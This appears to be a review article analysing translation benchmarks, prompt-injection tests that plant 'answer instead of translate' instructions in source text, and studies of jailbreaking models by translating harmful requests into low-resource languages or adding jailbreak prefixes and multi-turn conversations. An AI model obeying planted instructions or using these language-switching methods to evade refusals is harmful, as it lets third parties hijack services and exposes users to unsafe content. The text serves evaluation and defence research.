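The program MT-breaker sends a seed text to the translation system under attack, shows the text and its translation to a language model, and asks the model to make the text harder to translate. After ten rounds, it selects the version whose translation has the worst automatic quality score. In one case, "Another one has been found!" became "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!", which a person might still write.

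The experiments used 100 English seeds from WMT 2024, five target languages and four systems. One automatic score for translation quality fell from 89.8 on the seeds to 67.5 on the rewritten texts. A language model rated the naturalness of the texts at 92.9 before rewriting and 82.7 after. The texts that the program wrote without seeds were the hardest to translate and the least natural, with a quality score of 45.4 and a naturalness rating of 29.8.

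Rewrites aimed at one system also lowered the scores of others. The table shows how scores changed when MT-breaker rewrote seed texts to make Gemini 2.5 Flash fail. Each score is the average of two automatic scores.

| System | Score on seeds | Score on rewrites | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (the target) | 89.23 | 77.35 | 11.88 |
| Google Translate | 85.63 | 74.83 | 10.80 |
| Gemma 3 | 89.26 | 81.49 | 7.77 |
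| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.94 | 83.35 | 6.59 |
| o4-mini | 92.00 | 86.17 | 5.83 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, which MT-breaker never attacked, still lost about half as many points as the target model. The models could share weaknesses, or the texts could be hard for anyone to translate, and there is good evidence for the second explanation. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues hired professionals to translate the same texts into Czech and German. In four comparisons, the professionals' translations of the seed-based rewrites scored only 1.3 to 3.7 points above Gemini's. Annotators marked some of the texts written without seeds as untranslatable. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model learned from internet discussions of what human translators find difficult.

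A test set made this way ranks systems unfairly because it concentrates on the weaknesses of the system it targets. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues warn against using it to rank systems. They suggest attacking each system separately and comparing how badly each one does on its own set, which amounts to comparing systems under an adaptive attack.

### Submitting sentences to the Last Translation Benchmark

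For the Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues asked people to find examples that make translation systems fail. The benchmark contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, which 260 contributors from 177 institutions helped write between May and September 2026. Anyone with at least ten accepted examples could become a co-author. About 94% of the examples are plain text and average 19 words, while the rest include images, audio or video. Nearly three-quarters of the examples test translation into English.

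In one of the simplest examples, the contributor chose English to Czech and entered the source sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The record implies that both nurses are men, but the usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". A translator therefore has to notice the clue and choose another word.

The contributor then wrote a correct translation to prove that one exists. It uses the masculine noun *zdravotníci* for the two men. Next, the platform showed the contributor translations by up to ten systems. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had all used the plural of *sestra*.

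After reading the machine translations, the contributor wrote a verification rule, a test that any acceptable translation must pass. This rule forbids *sestra* and similar words because they imply women. An example may have several rules, with an average of 1.8. A language model checks every translation against every rule, and a translation succeeds only if it passes them all. The platform accepts a submission only if the human translation passes and no more than two of the ten machine translations do.

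Finally, a second contributor fluent in the languages reviews the example and either approves it or returns it with comments. The reviewer checks that an expert given the same input could have translated it correctly, and that the fault is serious enough for a reader to notice. The human translation and this review guard against untranslatable text, which MT-breaker sometimes produced.

A rule makes grading easier than translating. A judge model that missed the clue about the men's record when translating will probably miss it again when grading, but it can easily check for a forbidden word. However, the test is narrow because the rule covers only gender. The human translation passes even though it uses *zdravotníci*, which is broader than "nurses" and can include other health workers.

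Most of the difficulties are familiar. Linguists applied the researchers' classification to part of the set, and a language model then applied it to the full set. It counts 1,086 examples that involve metaphors, 986 that involve cultural knowledge and 948 that involve words with several meanings. Some examples require the translator to consider the purpose of the sentence. An Italian question asks how to say *formaggio* in English, and most systems produce "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. Contributors also tried to trick the systems. The classification marks 118 examples as deliberately confusing, including one in which the translator must turn an English sentence without vowels into a German one without vowels.

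### Pass rates and judge scores

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues tested 29 systems on 911 of the text examples. The table gives some of their results. The pass rate is the share of translations that passed every rule, and the judge score rates the general quality of the same translations. The open model Gemma 4 did both kinds of grading, and it was not shown the rules when it scored quality.

| Translator | On show to contributors | Pass rate | Judge score |
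|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | – | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 43.8% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 34.4% | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | no | 21.0% | 84.7 |
| Kimi K3 | no | 17.9% | 80.1 |
| Gemma 4 | yes | 12.0% | 84.8 |
| Google Translate | yes | 2.9% | 61.9 |
| NLLB 3.3B | no | 2.0% | 47.0 |

The judge scores are generous. On the scale used, 65 to 80 means a good translation that needs only light proofreading. Gemma 4 gave its own translations 84.8, although it found that 88% of them broke a rule, and it scored the human translations lower. All six language models that served as judges rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones.

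Automatic metrics that don't use a reference translation had similar trouble. One version of COMET scored the human translations below those of all 29 systems. Kalikman and colleagues relied largely on other metrics of this type, as did Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, so their scores for unusual text may also be unreliable.

Rules also made graders more consistent. Judge models tend to favour their own work. As a general judge, Gemma 4 ranked its own translations higher than the other judges did, by 27.6% of the ranking's length. With rules, the gap shrank to 8.9%.

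The human translations had an unfair advantage, however, because the same person wrote both the translation and the rules. To check for this, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues had 22 other bilingual annotators rate translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Once the annotators saw the rules, the average score for the human translations rose from 81.4 to 90.8, while Gemini's fell from 77.0 to 68.1.

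This change may mean that the annotators missed real errors until a rule pointed them out, as judge models do, or that they noticed the errors but thought them minor, then deferred to the rule. Either way, people who didn't know what to look for found Gemini's translations nearly as good as the human ones, even though Gemini's pass rate was 43.8% and the human translations' was 99.1%. The order of the systems changed less. The rule-based rankings agreed closely with the annotators' (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is identical order), while the judges' rankings agreed much less (0.35).

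In another experiment, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues put the rules in the prompt, and the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, it reached only 12.9%. The researchers conclude that the models can usually avoid these errors but cannot tell where they are likely to make them. That seems right for the nurse example, since any of these models can surely produce a masculine Czech noun.

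But many of the rules contain the answer. The rule for one Japanese slang term includes its meaning, spam accounts, so a model that had never seen the term could still pass. The 89.8% figure therefore reflects both applying knowledge the model already had and copying knowledge from the rule. It is also a poor measure of performance in ordinary use, because a person who needs a translation can rarely supply such a hint.

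### What low pass rates can support

Low scores are partly built into the Last Translation Benchmark, which accepts an example only if at most two of ten systems pass it. However good the systems are, their average pass rate on accepted examples cannot exceed 20%. On the 911 test examples, the ten systems that contributors could see average 15.0%. The 20% limit and the 15.0% average are not strictly comparable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did the checking on the platform while Gemma 4 did it for the results, and the ten systems varied with the language pair. Still, the entry rule accounts for most of the gap between 15% and 100%.

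The researchers then selected for difficulty again, choosing the 911 examples partly because they were the hardest in the collection, so pass rates on the full set would probably be higher.

The cap limits the average across systems, but a single system could still pass every example, as long as no more than one other system passed each of them. Gemini's 43.8% and its large lead over Google Translate are therefore real results on these examples.

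Neither number estimates everyday quality, as Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues stress. Suppose one system mistranslates 10 of every 1,000 ordinary sentences and another mistranslates 500. Both would score zero on a test made only of sentences that both get wrong. Estimating everyday quality would require knowing how many ordinary sentences the contributors tried and rejected. The only clue is that they averaged ten translation attempts per valid submission, and some of those attempts were presumably revisions of the same sentence.

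The sentences were also hard for the 19 of 29 systems that were not visible during selection. Their median pass rate was about 4%, compared with 10% for the ten visible systems. The best of the 19, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 21.0%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both visible. If the selection had only collected quirks of the visible systems, the others should have done better. The difficulty therefore clearly transfers between systems, as it did with MT-breaker, and here the human translations show that the sentences can be translated.

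This is a weak test of how much the selection lowered the visible systems' scores, though, because the hidden systems may be less capable. A fair test would need a hidden system that matches Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary text, and the comparison includes no obvious candidate.

On a few examples, systems that are usually weaker do better than stronger ones. In one, the task is to translate an English text into French, but the text opens with a bracketed note that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models followed the note and answered in Japanese. Google Translate, one of the weakest systems on the benchmark overall, translated the note into French along with the rest of the text. The benchmark has too few such examples to compare systems on this failure, but WMT 2024 had a test suite dedicated to it.

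## Tests that plant instructions in text to be translated

The bracketed note that led models to translate into Japanese instead of French was a prompt injection. Zhifan Sun and Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone built two much larger tests of the same failure. Their results are relevant to whether more capable models are more robust, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow a planted one.

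### An injection task that defeated larger models

Tests of this kind go back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. One of them has 1,000 examples of prompt injection. Each example tells the model to do a simple task, such as repeating or capitalising words, and to ignore any instructions in the input that follows, which contains one. People who checked a sample always agreed with the intended answer.

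The contest scored this task by loss. If a model gives the correct continuation a probability of *p*, its loss on that example is −ln *p*, so lower is better. Loss can rise a lot without changing the model's behaviour. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the correct continuation is still the most likely one. The results therefore show whether larger models did better or worse, but not how often they followed the planted instruction.

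As models grew, their performance on the prompt injection task improved at first and then got worse, a pattern that McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. They suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. This is a good explanation for another winning task, in which larger models correct a typo that they were told to copy. It fits prompt injection less well, because the planted instruction is in the prompt too. For the explanation to hold, models would have to learn a habit of following the latest instruction during training.

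Performance that falls as models grow sometimes recovers in still larger ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. At this size, performance recovered on six tasks. It improved throughout on one and kept falling on the other four, including prompt injection.

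Wei and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it. In an injection test, the distractor would be the planted instruction. Putting one worked example in the prompt made the injection trend U-shaped too, but the 540-billion-parameter model still did worse than the 1-billion-parameter model, or not much better. The recovery in performance on the other tasks is therefore weak evidence that scale will solve prompt injection.

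### Translating a question instead of answering it

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, applied prompt injection tests to translation. They started with the 817 English questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully. They used a dedicated translation model to translate the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian, then removed bad translations by hand. In the clean test, a model translated a question into or out of English. In the adversarial test, they added an instruction before the question, in the same language, to answer the question instead of translating it.

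BLEU is a poor way to score this test. In one of the paper's examples, the reference translation is "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation, which has "films" instead of "movies" and ends with "for offensiveness", scored 23. The sentence "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive", which answers the question, scored 39. The answer shares a run of six words with the reference, and BLEU rewards that even though the sentence is no longer a question. (A standard BLEU calculation on the printed sentences gives about 44 for the translation and 45 for the answer, so the published gap may be too large. A near tie would be no more useful, though.)

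Sun and Miceli-Barone instead measured the share of outputs that end with a question mark, and called this accuracy. The measure is easy to apply in any of the five languages, but it doesn't reflect translation quality, and any question counts as a success, even an untranslated one. A blank output counts as a failure, even though the model has not followed the planted instruction. The researchers therefore read some of the outputs and found that several apparent trends were artefacts.

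### Real declines and artefacts

The experiments covered six model families, with models ranging from 61 million to 175 billion parameters. Not every family was tested on the same languages or with the same kind of prompt.

| Models | Worked example in the prompt | Accuracy under attack as models grow | What the outputs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | no | no clear trend, with a dip and recovery from English to German | the dip comes from blank outputs |
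| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | yes | rises, then falls sharply, into German and French | in the printed example, the largest InstructGPT model answers the question |
| Llama 2 | no | falls in every direction | out of English, the models repeat the English question |
| Llama 2 | yes | rises, or dips slightly and recovers | – |
| Llama 2-chat | varies | falls, then recovers | – |

A question mark can be a misleading sign of a correct translation, as Llama 2's results without an example show. When asked to translate out of English, the models often copied the English question, which earned high accuracy but a BLEU score below 10. Sun and Miceli-Barone rightly discount the trend with model size in those directions. The decline in accuracy with size when translating into English is more credible, but Llama 2's accuracy without an example also fell with size on clean questions. Larger models may simply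 have been more inclined to answer questions, with or without a planted instruction.

The decline in OpenAI's models looks more genuine. Accuracy peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then dropped, much like the inverted U in the earlier contest. In an example from the paper, when asked to translate "Why do veins appear blue?" into German, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model explained in German that the blood in the veins contains a lot of oxygen. The 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote an ungrammatical German question about blood vessels and left out the planted sentence.

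The smaller model succeeded and the larger one failed by the question-mark measure, but neither produced a correct translation. The smaller models may have seemed robust partly because they understood the planted instruction poorly or could not answer the question in German. That would still produce inverse scaling, but it would not show that the smaller models were better at keeping to the designer's task.

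### One worked example, and newer training

Adding one example of a sentence and its translation to the prompt removed most of the decline in Llama 2. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found on the original injection task. The example likely helps because it shows the model what to do with the text that follows.

However, a worked example does not solve the problem for every model. Sun and Miceli-Barone also gave one to OpenAI's models, and accuracy still fell at the largest size. They write that falling or uneven trends are especially common without examples. This is true of Llama 2 but does not explain their results for GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

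Later training made a larger difference. Two GPT-3.5 models, which the researchers describe as the same size as the largest InstructGPT model, reversed the decline. In the example about veins, both correctly translated the planted sentence along with the question.

Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest two possible causes: training on computer code and training to follow instructions. Instruction training cannot be the whole explanation, because the InstructGPT model that answered the question had also learned to follow instructions. OpenAI probably changed several things between these models, so comparing them cannot identify the cause. Still, the results show that models of the same size can respond to the same injection in opposite ways.

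Of the three Llama 2-chat models, which Meta trained to follow instructions, the middle-sized one did worst under attack. This U-shape means that these models did not get steadily worse with size either, although they had improved steadily on clean questions without an example. Three sizes are too few to predict what a larger model would do.

### Questions in English

Models also ended their output with a question mark less often when the source text was in English. Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that questions distract a model more when they are in the language it handles best. They call this inverse scaling with the amount of training data, since English dominates that data. The table gives their average accuracies for two languages and the declines calculated from them.

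| Direction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Absolute decline | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.904 | 0.629 | 27.5 points | 30% |
| English to German | 0.731 | 0.486 | 24.5 points | 34% |
| French to English | 0.926 | 0.734 | 19.2 points | 21% |
| English to French | 0.739 | 0.545 | 19.4 points | 26% |

Most of the gap between the two translation directions exists without the attack. English–German accuracy was 17 points lower than German–English accuracy on clean questions and 14 points lower under attack. English sources lost a somewhat larger share of their clean score, so the attack may have worked a little better in English, but the effect is much smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

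The comparison also changes more than the language of the question. Translating from English to German requires a model to write German, which is harder for a model trained mostly on English. T5 and FLAN-T5 were tested only on translation out of English, so their blank outputs lowered only that side of the comparison. Llama 2's habit of copying English questions raised it. A better test would keep the target language fixed and change only the language of the attack. (Whether refusals are weaker in low-resource languages is a separate issue, because there the harmful request is the user's own.)

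### The test suite at WMT 2024

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) extended the experiment to the systems in that year's WMT translation competition. They used eleven language pairs, nine of them from English, and five attack formats. One format, the direct attack, is close to the original attack. The other four imitate a finished translation, then give a new instruction and a question. Two of these include an example of an answered question, and two package the text as JSON, a data format that an application might use for its own requests.

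The suite covered large general-purpose language models, language models tuned for translation, anonymous online services and a mixed group with other or unknown architectures. The general-purpose models included Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, none of which is current. The competition's organisers gave these models four worked examples in each prompt, the remedy that had worked for Llama 2, so the results are a stronger test of it.

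Miceli-Barone and Sun measured resistance by averaging several scores into what they call the average win, which is higher when a system keeps translating. The scores include the share of outputs that end with a question mark, the share in the right language, and the share closer to the reference translation than to a list of possible answers. A GPT-4 judge also classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

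| Type of system | Clean | Direct | Task switch | Task switch with example | JSON | JSON with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Translation-tuned language models | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Online services | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Other systems | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

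The first three groups scored almost the same on clean questions, so an ordinary test would not have shown how differently they respond to the direct attack. General models lost 37% of their clean score, translation-tuned models 13% and online services 2%. Giving the general models four worked examples evidently did not protect them.

Miceli-Barone and Sun think that tuning for translation steers models away from other tasks, which seems right. During such training, a model translates every text it sees, including any that contain instructions. Some translation systems may be robust simply because they have never learned to answer questions.

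The table supports the paper's claim that the online services are the most robust, but only for the direct attack. In the other formats, they are within a point of the translation-tuned models. For general models, the direct attack did more damage than every other format except JSON with an example, which contradicts the paper's suggestion that damage rises steadily with the complexity of the attack.

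### Problems with the judge and the attack score

The judge model seems to have misclassified many outputs in the task-switch formats. Miceli-Barone and Sun report that one online service scored 82.9 BLEU against the English–Russian reference translation when the attack included an example. Nearly all of its outputs ended with a question mark, yet the judge classified 78% of them as answers and none as translations.

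The source text in this format contains both a question and its answer, so a faithful translation also contains an answer, which may have led the judge to mislabel translations as answers. At least some of the high rate of judged answers in the task-switch formats is judge error, although the paper attributes that rate to systems answering instead of translating.

The second summary score, the "successful attack" average, has a different problem. It combines the measures that should rise when a system answers instead of translating, but it is already about 0.27 with no attack. For online services it is 0.26 on clean questions and 0.20 under the direct attack, which would mean that attacks succeeded more often when there were none. Claude 3 scored only 0.82 rather than 1 from English to Spanish, although the judge classified every output as an answer.

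The score can still help compare systems, since 0.82 is clearly worse than 0.20. But a score of 0.27 does not mean that 27% of attacks succeeded, and the high floor makes the differences between systems look smaller than they are.

### Whether better translators resist better

Miceli-Barone and Sun plotted this attack score against clean BLEU for 37 systems and concluded that systems with better clean translations generally resist attacks better. The fitted line slopes in that direction, but clean BLEU accounts for only 14% of the variation in the attack score (R² = 0.14). The slope is also shallow. An extra 20 BLEU points, a huge improvement in translation, correspond to a fall of only 0.03 in the attack score, while the systems' scores range from roughly 0.2 to 0.55.

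Even this weak relation may partly reflect which languages each system translated. Not every system covered every pair, and BLEU scores differ greatly between languages. Claude 3's clean score was 77.4 into Spanish but 1.9 into Japanese. The Japanese score understates Claude 3's ability, probably because BLEU counts shared words and Japanese does not put spaces between words. A system that translated only into Japanese or Chinese would therefore score near the bottom on BLEU however well it translated.

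Looking at one language pair avoids that problem. These are the six general models on English–Ukrainian, ordered by clean score.

| Model | Clean BLEU | Outputs judged to be answers under the direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 62.7 | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 | 54.8 | 69.4% |
| Command R+ | 52.2 | 22.5% |
| Aya 23 | 49.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8 | 87.3% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 47.7 | 12.5% |

Here the best translator was the easiest to divert and the worst was the hardest. Six models are too few to establish a trend in the opposite direction, but the English–Russian results are similar. Claude 3 also had the highest average clean BLEU of the general models across the nine pairs from English, yet the judge classified 99.5% of its outputs under the direct attack as answers. The judge's errors in other formats don't undermine this result, because only about 1% of those outputs ended with a question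 mark and 7% were in the target language.

A system's type predicts its resistance to the direct attack much better than its BLEU score on clean questions does. Online services averaged 42.9 BLEU on those questions, slightly below the general models' 43.7, but lost almost nothing under the direct attack. Isolating the effect of model size would take controlled experiments like those on safety training, because these systems also differ in architecture, training and prompts.

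### Attacks in English and in other languages

The suite also allows a better test of the language effect. For Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese, Miceli-Barone and Sun presented both the planted instruction and the question in either English or the expected source language, with the same target language. They report that English attacks lowered performance, particularly for online services and sometimes for general models.

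Their own table mostly shows the opposite for general models. It gives the English result minus the non-English one, so a positive difference in average win means that systems resisted English attacks better. The difference is +0.27 for general models under the direct attack. Recalculating it from the individual results confirms the sign, with an average win of 0.74 for English attacks and 0.47 for Czech and Japanese ones. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 0.97 on Czech–Ukrainian when the attack was in English and 0.27 when it was in Czech. Only one of the five formats, JSON without an example, has a negative difference for general models.

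Translation-tuned models also did better against English attacks in every format. The description in the text fits the results for the online services. Their average win was lower with English attacks in all five formats, though only by 0.01 under the direct attack.

The online services' losses came mostly from output in the wrong language. In the four task-switch formats, when the source was English, the share of outputs in the correct language fell by 30 to 65 percentage points, while the share judged to be answers rose by at most 9. A service set to translate from Japanese had received English text and may have left much of it unchanged, which is a different fault from obeying the planted instruction.

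The direct attack appears to be an exception, because the share of online services' outputs judged to be answers was 17 points higher when the attack was in English. But the judge is unreliable here too, since it classified 34% of GPT-4's outputs and 40% of one online service's outputs as answers even on clean Japanese–Chinese questions.

These results weaken the idea that English instructions are especially distracting. When the target language stayed fixed, general models resisted English instructions better, so the target language and the mix of models probably explain much of the earlier gap between German–English and English–German. The new comparison covers only two language pairs and is also confounded, because the English text was not in the expected input language, which may have made the attack easier to recognise.

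### Whether following the planted instruction is a mistake

A model that answers the question has arguably done nothing wrong. Sun and Miceli-Barone's simplest prompt consists of an instruction to translate, a colon, and the source text, which begins with an instruction not to translate. Nothing in the prompt indicates that different people wrote the two parts. A person who received this message from a colleague might well assume that the colleague had changed their mind, and answer the question. If so, larger models may do worse on the test because they are better at inferring what a user probably wants.

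The objection is strongest for prompts without an example. It could explain why one example helped Llama 2, since the example makes the intended task clearer. It is weaker for the WMT suite, where Claude 3 still answered nearly every question despite seeing four examples before each source text. Sun and Miceli-Barone's prompt for Llama 2-chat put the translation instruction in the system prompt, separate from the user's text. The smallest and largest of those models did better than the middle one, so this separation alone did not determine how well a model did.

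Whether the model's reading was reasonable hardly matters to the designer of a translation service, who can't check every text that people send through it. A customer who receives an email in German containing an instruction needs a translation of that instruction. If the model carries it out instead, the customer doesn't get the translation, and the sender of the email has decided what the service does.

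In this test the result is only an unwanted answer about veins or films, but the hidden line in a candidate's CV worked the same way. The online services also show that a system can translate such a text as written. But a system that treats all input as text to translate is less flexible, because it cannot take a user's request to make the tone more formal.

I think the designer's view is right for a dedicated translation service, but it does not settle how to interpret inverse scaling. In a fair test of robustness, the prompt should state explicitly that everything in the source text, including any instructions, is to be translated. If larger models still answered the questions instead of translating them, ambiguity in the prompt could not explain the failure.

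The competition's rules now make such a test easier to run. The call for test suites (WMT, 2026) lets contributors write their own prompt for each source text and allows texts with several paragraphs. The 2024 suite was limited to single lines, which ruled out attacks that depend on formatting. The papers on the 2026 suites are due to appear in October.

Newer models may still have this problem, since most of those tested in the Last Translation Benchmark followed the bracketed note. However, that is one example, and a note about the target language is easier to mistake for a genuine request than an order not to translate is.

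## Unsafe requests put to models in different languages

Safety testers give models requests that are harmful in themselves, unlike the harmless instructions planted in the injection tests. To find out whether a model's refusals depend on language, they translate a list of these requests from English and compare the rate of unsafe answers in each language. If the translations are faithful, the request is the same in every language, so any difference in the rates should come from how the model handles the language. In practice, the rates also depend on the quality of the translations and on how the testers grade answers that are neither harmful nor refusals.

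### Ordinary users and attackers

A translated request can represent either an ordinary user or an attacker. An ordinary user writes in Bengali because it is their language, and may get an unsafe answer without trying to. The relevant figure for this user is the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali. An attacker may speak only English and choose Bengali because the model refuses less often in it. Since attackers can machine-translate both the request and the answer and try one language after another, their success is better measured by the share of requests that succeed in at least one language.

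Deng, Zhang and colleagues measured both in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They collected 315 harmful requests in English and had native speakers translate them into nine other languages to make a test set called MultiJail. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train models, and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. They tested ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. The table shows the share of requests that received an unsafe answer.

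| Language of the request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |
| At least one non-English language | 44.76% | 27.30% |

The study's best-known finding is that unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (3.4 times for ChatGPT and 2.8 times for GPT-4). ChatGPT's ratio depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.25% of its answers were unsafe. Its average for Swahili and Javanese was about 8.3%, lower than its average for the medium-resource languages. GPT-4's gap depends less on Bengali, since its average for Swahili and Javanese was still 8.9%.

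To imitate a more determined attacker, Deng and colleagues also put an English jailbreak instruction, then widely shared online, before each request. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72.06% in English and an average of 80.92% in the other languages, while GPT-4's rose to 28.25% in English and an average of 40.71% in the others. The rates differed much less between high-resource and low-resource languages than they had without the instruction. The English jailbreak had already defeated most of ChatGPT's safety training, so changing the language could add little.

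### Where the figure of 79% comes from

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested the same version of GPT-4 with 520 requests from AdvBench, an English set of harmful instructions. They translated the requests into twelve languages with Google Translate and graded the answers by hand. Later work often cites their result as an attack success rate of 79% in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) cite it this way in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies.

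The 79.04% and 15% figures are not directly comparable. The first combines Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four. The second is an upper limit for each high- or medium-resource language separately.

| Group of four languages | Average rate | Highest single rate | Success in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 53.1% (Zulu) | 79.0% |
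| Medium-resource | 8.3% | 13.3% (Bengali) | 21.9% |
| High-resource, without English | 3.4% | 6.5% (Hindi) | 11.0% |

The gap is large in every column, so the paper's main conclusion does not depend on the pooling. But a speaker of Zulu faced a rate of 53%, and a speaker of Guarani one of 16%. The 79% describes an attacker with four attempts. If success in one language had told nothing about success in another, the four separate rates would have produced a combined rate of 84%, so the pooled figure is roughly what four attempts should yield. (Deng and colleagues also report 79% for GPT-4, by coincidence. That figure is for an attacker who adds the jailbreak instruction and can choose among all their languages.)

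The low-resource gap is much wider in Yong and colleagues' study than in MultiJail, partly because the two studies classify languages differently. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as medium-resource, while Deng and colleagues, who created MultiJail, class it as low-resource. Their unsafe rates for GPT-4 in Bengali are similar, at 13.3% and 12.7% respectively, although the studies used different requests and only one used human translators. Comparing studies by language is therefore safer than comparing them by resource class.

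### Commercial models since 2023

Simply translating an unsafe request now seems to draw harmful answers from commercial models much less often than it used to. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven such models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They machine-translated MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and kept the 47 with the best translations. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. None of the seven is a current model, so the results do not show how today's leading systems behave.

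Marx and Dunaiski found no statistically significant effect of language on harmful answers (*p* = 0.089), but this is only weak evidence that there was none. All seven models had their lowest rate of harmful answers in English, and the study used so few requests that it could easily have missed a real difference between languages. DeepSeek-V3's 17.4% in Zulu, for example, corresponds to only eight requests.

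They also overstate the progress since 2023. They compare their results with a harmful rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, which they attribute to MultiJail. But with plain translation, ChatGPT's harmful rate averaged 14.92% across three low-resource languages, and the Bengali rate was high enough that the Swahili rate can't have exceeded 16.5%. The higher figure probably comes from the test that added a jailbreak instruction. The Zulu results are better evidence of improvement, since GPT-4 answered 53% of Yong and colleagues' requests harmfully and OpenAI's newer models stayed below 10% in their tests, although the two studies used different requests.

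Longer conversations were far more effective. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards a harmful answer. The rate of harmful answers across models ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English, from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in each language. On the whole, English was no safer than the other languages, although it had been somewhat safer with the jailbreak instruction in 2023. The comparison is slightly biased against English because the conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English.

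### Open models

Small open models still refuse unsafe requests far less often in some languages than in others. For *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 AdvBench requests into 17 other languages and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate averaged about 8% in the five languages with the most training text, including English, and over 70% in the nine with the least. It reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The rate varied less between languages for Aya-Expanse-8B, which averaged about 35% in the five lowest-resource languages. These rates count every answer that is not a refusal as a success, so they probably overstate the harm.

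A model can also give more unsafe answers in a language with more text available than in one with less. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful requests in English, 69 in Thai, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali. Japanese has far more text online than Thai, yet the model gave more than twice as many unsafe answers in Japanese.

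In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested larger and newer open models in up to 60 languages, starting from 200 requests in HarmBench, another English test set. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with and the share of matching harmless requests it refused. The localised requests replace a general term with something specific to a place, such as a local organisation.

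| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
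| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

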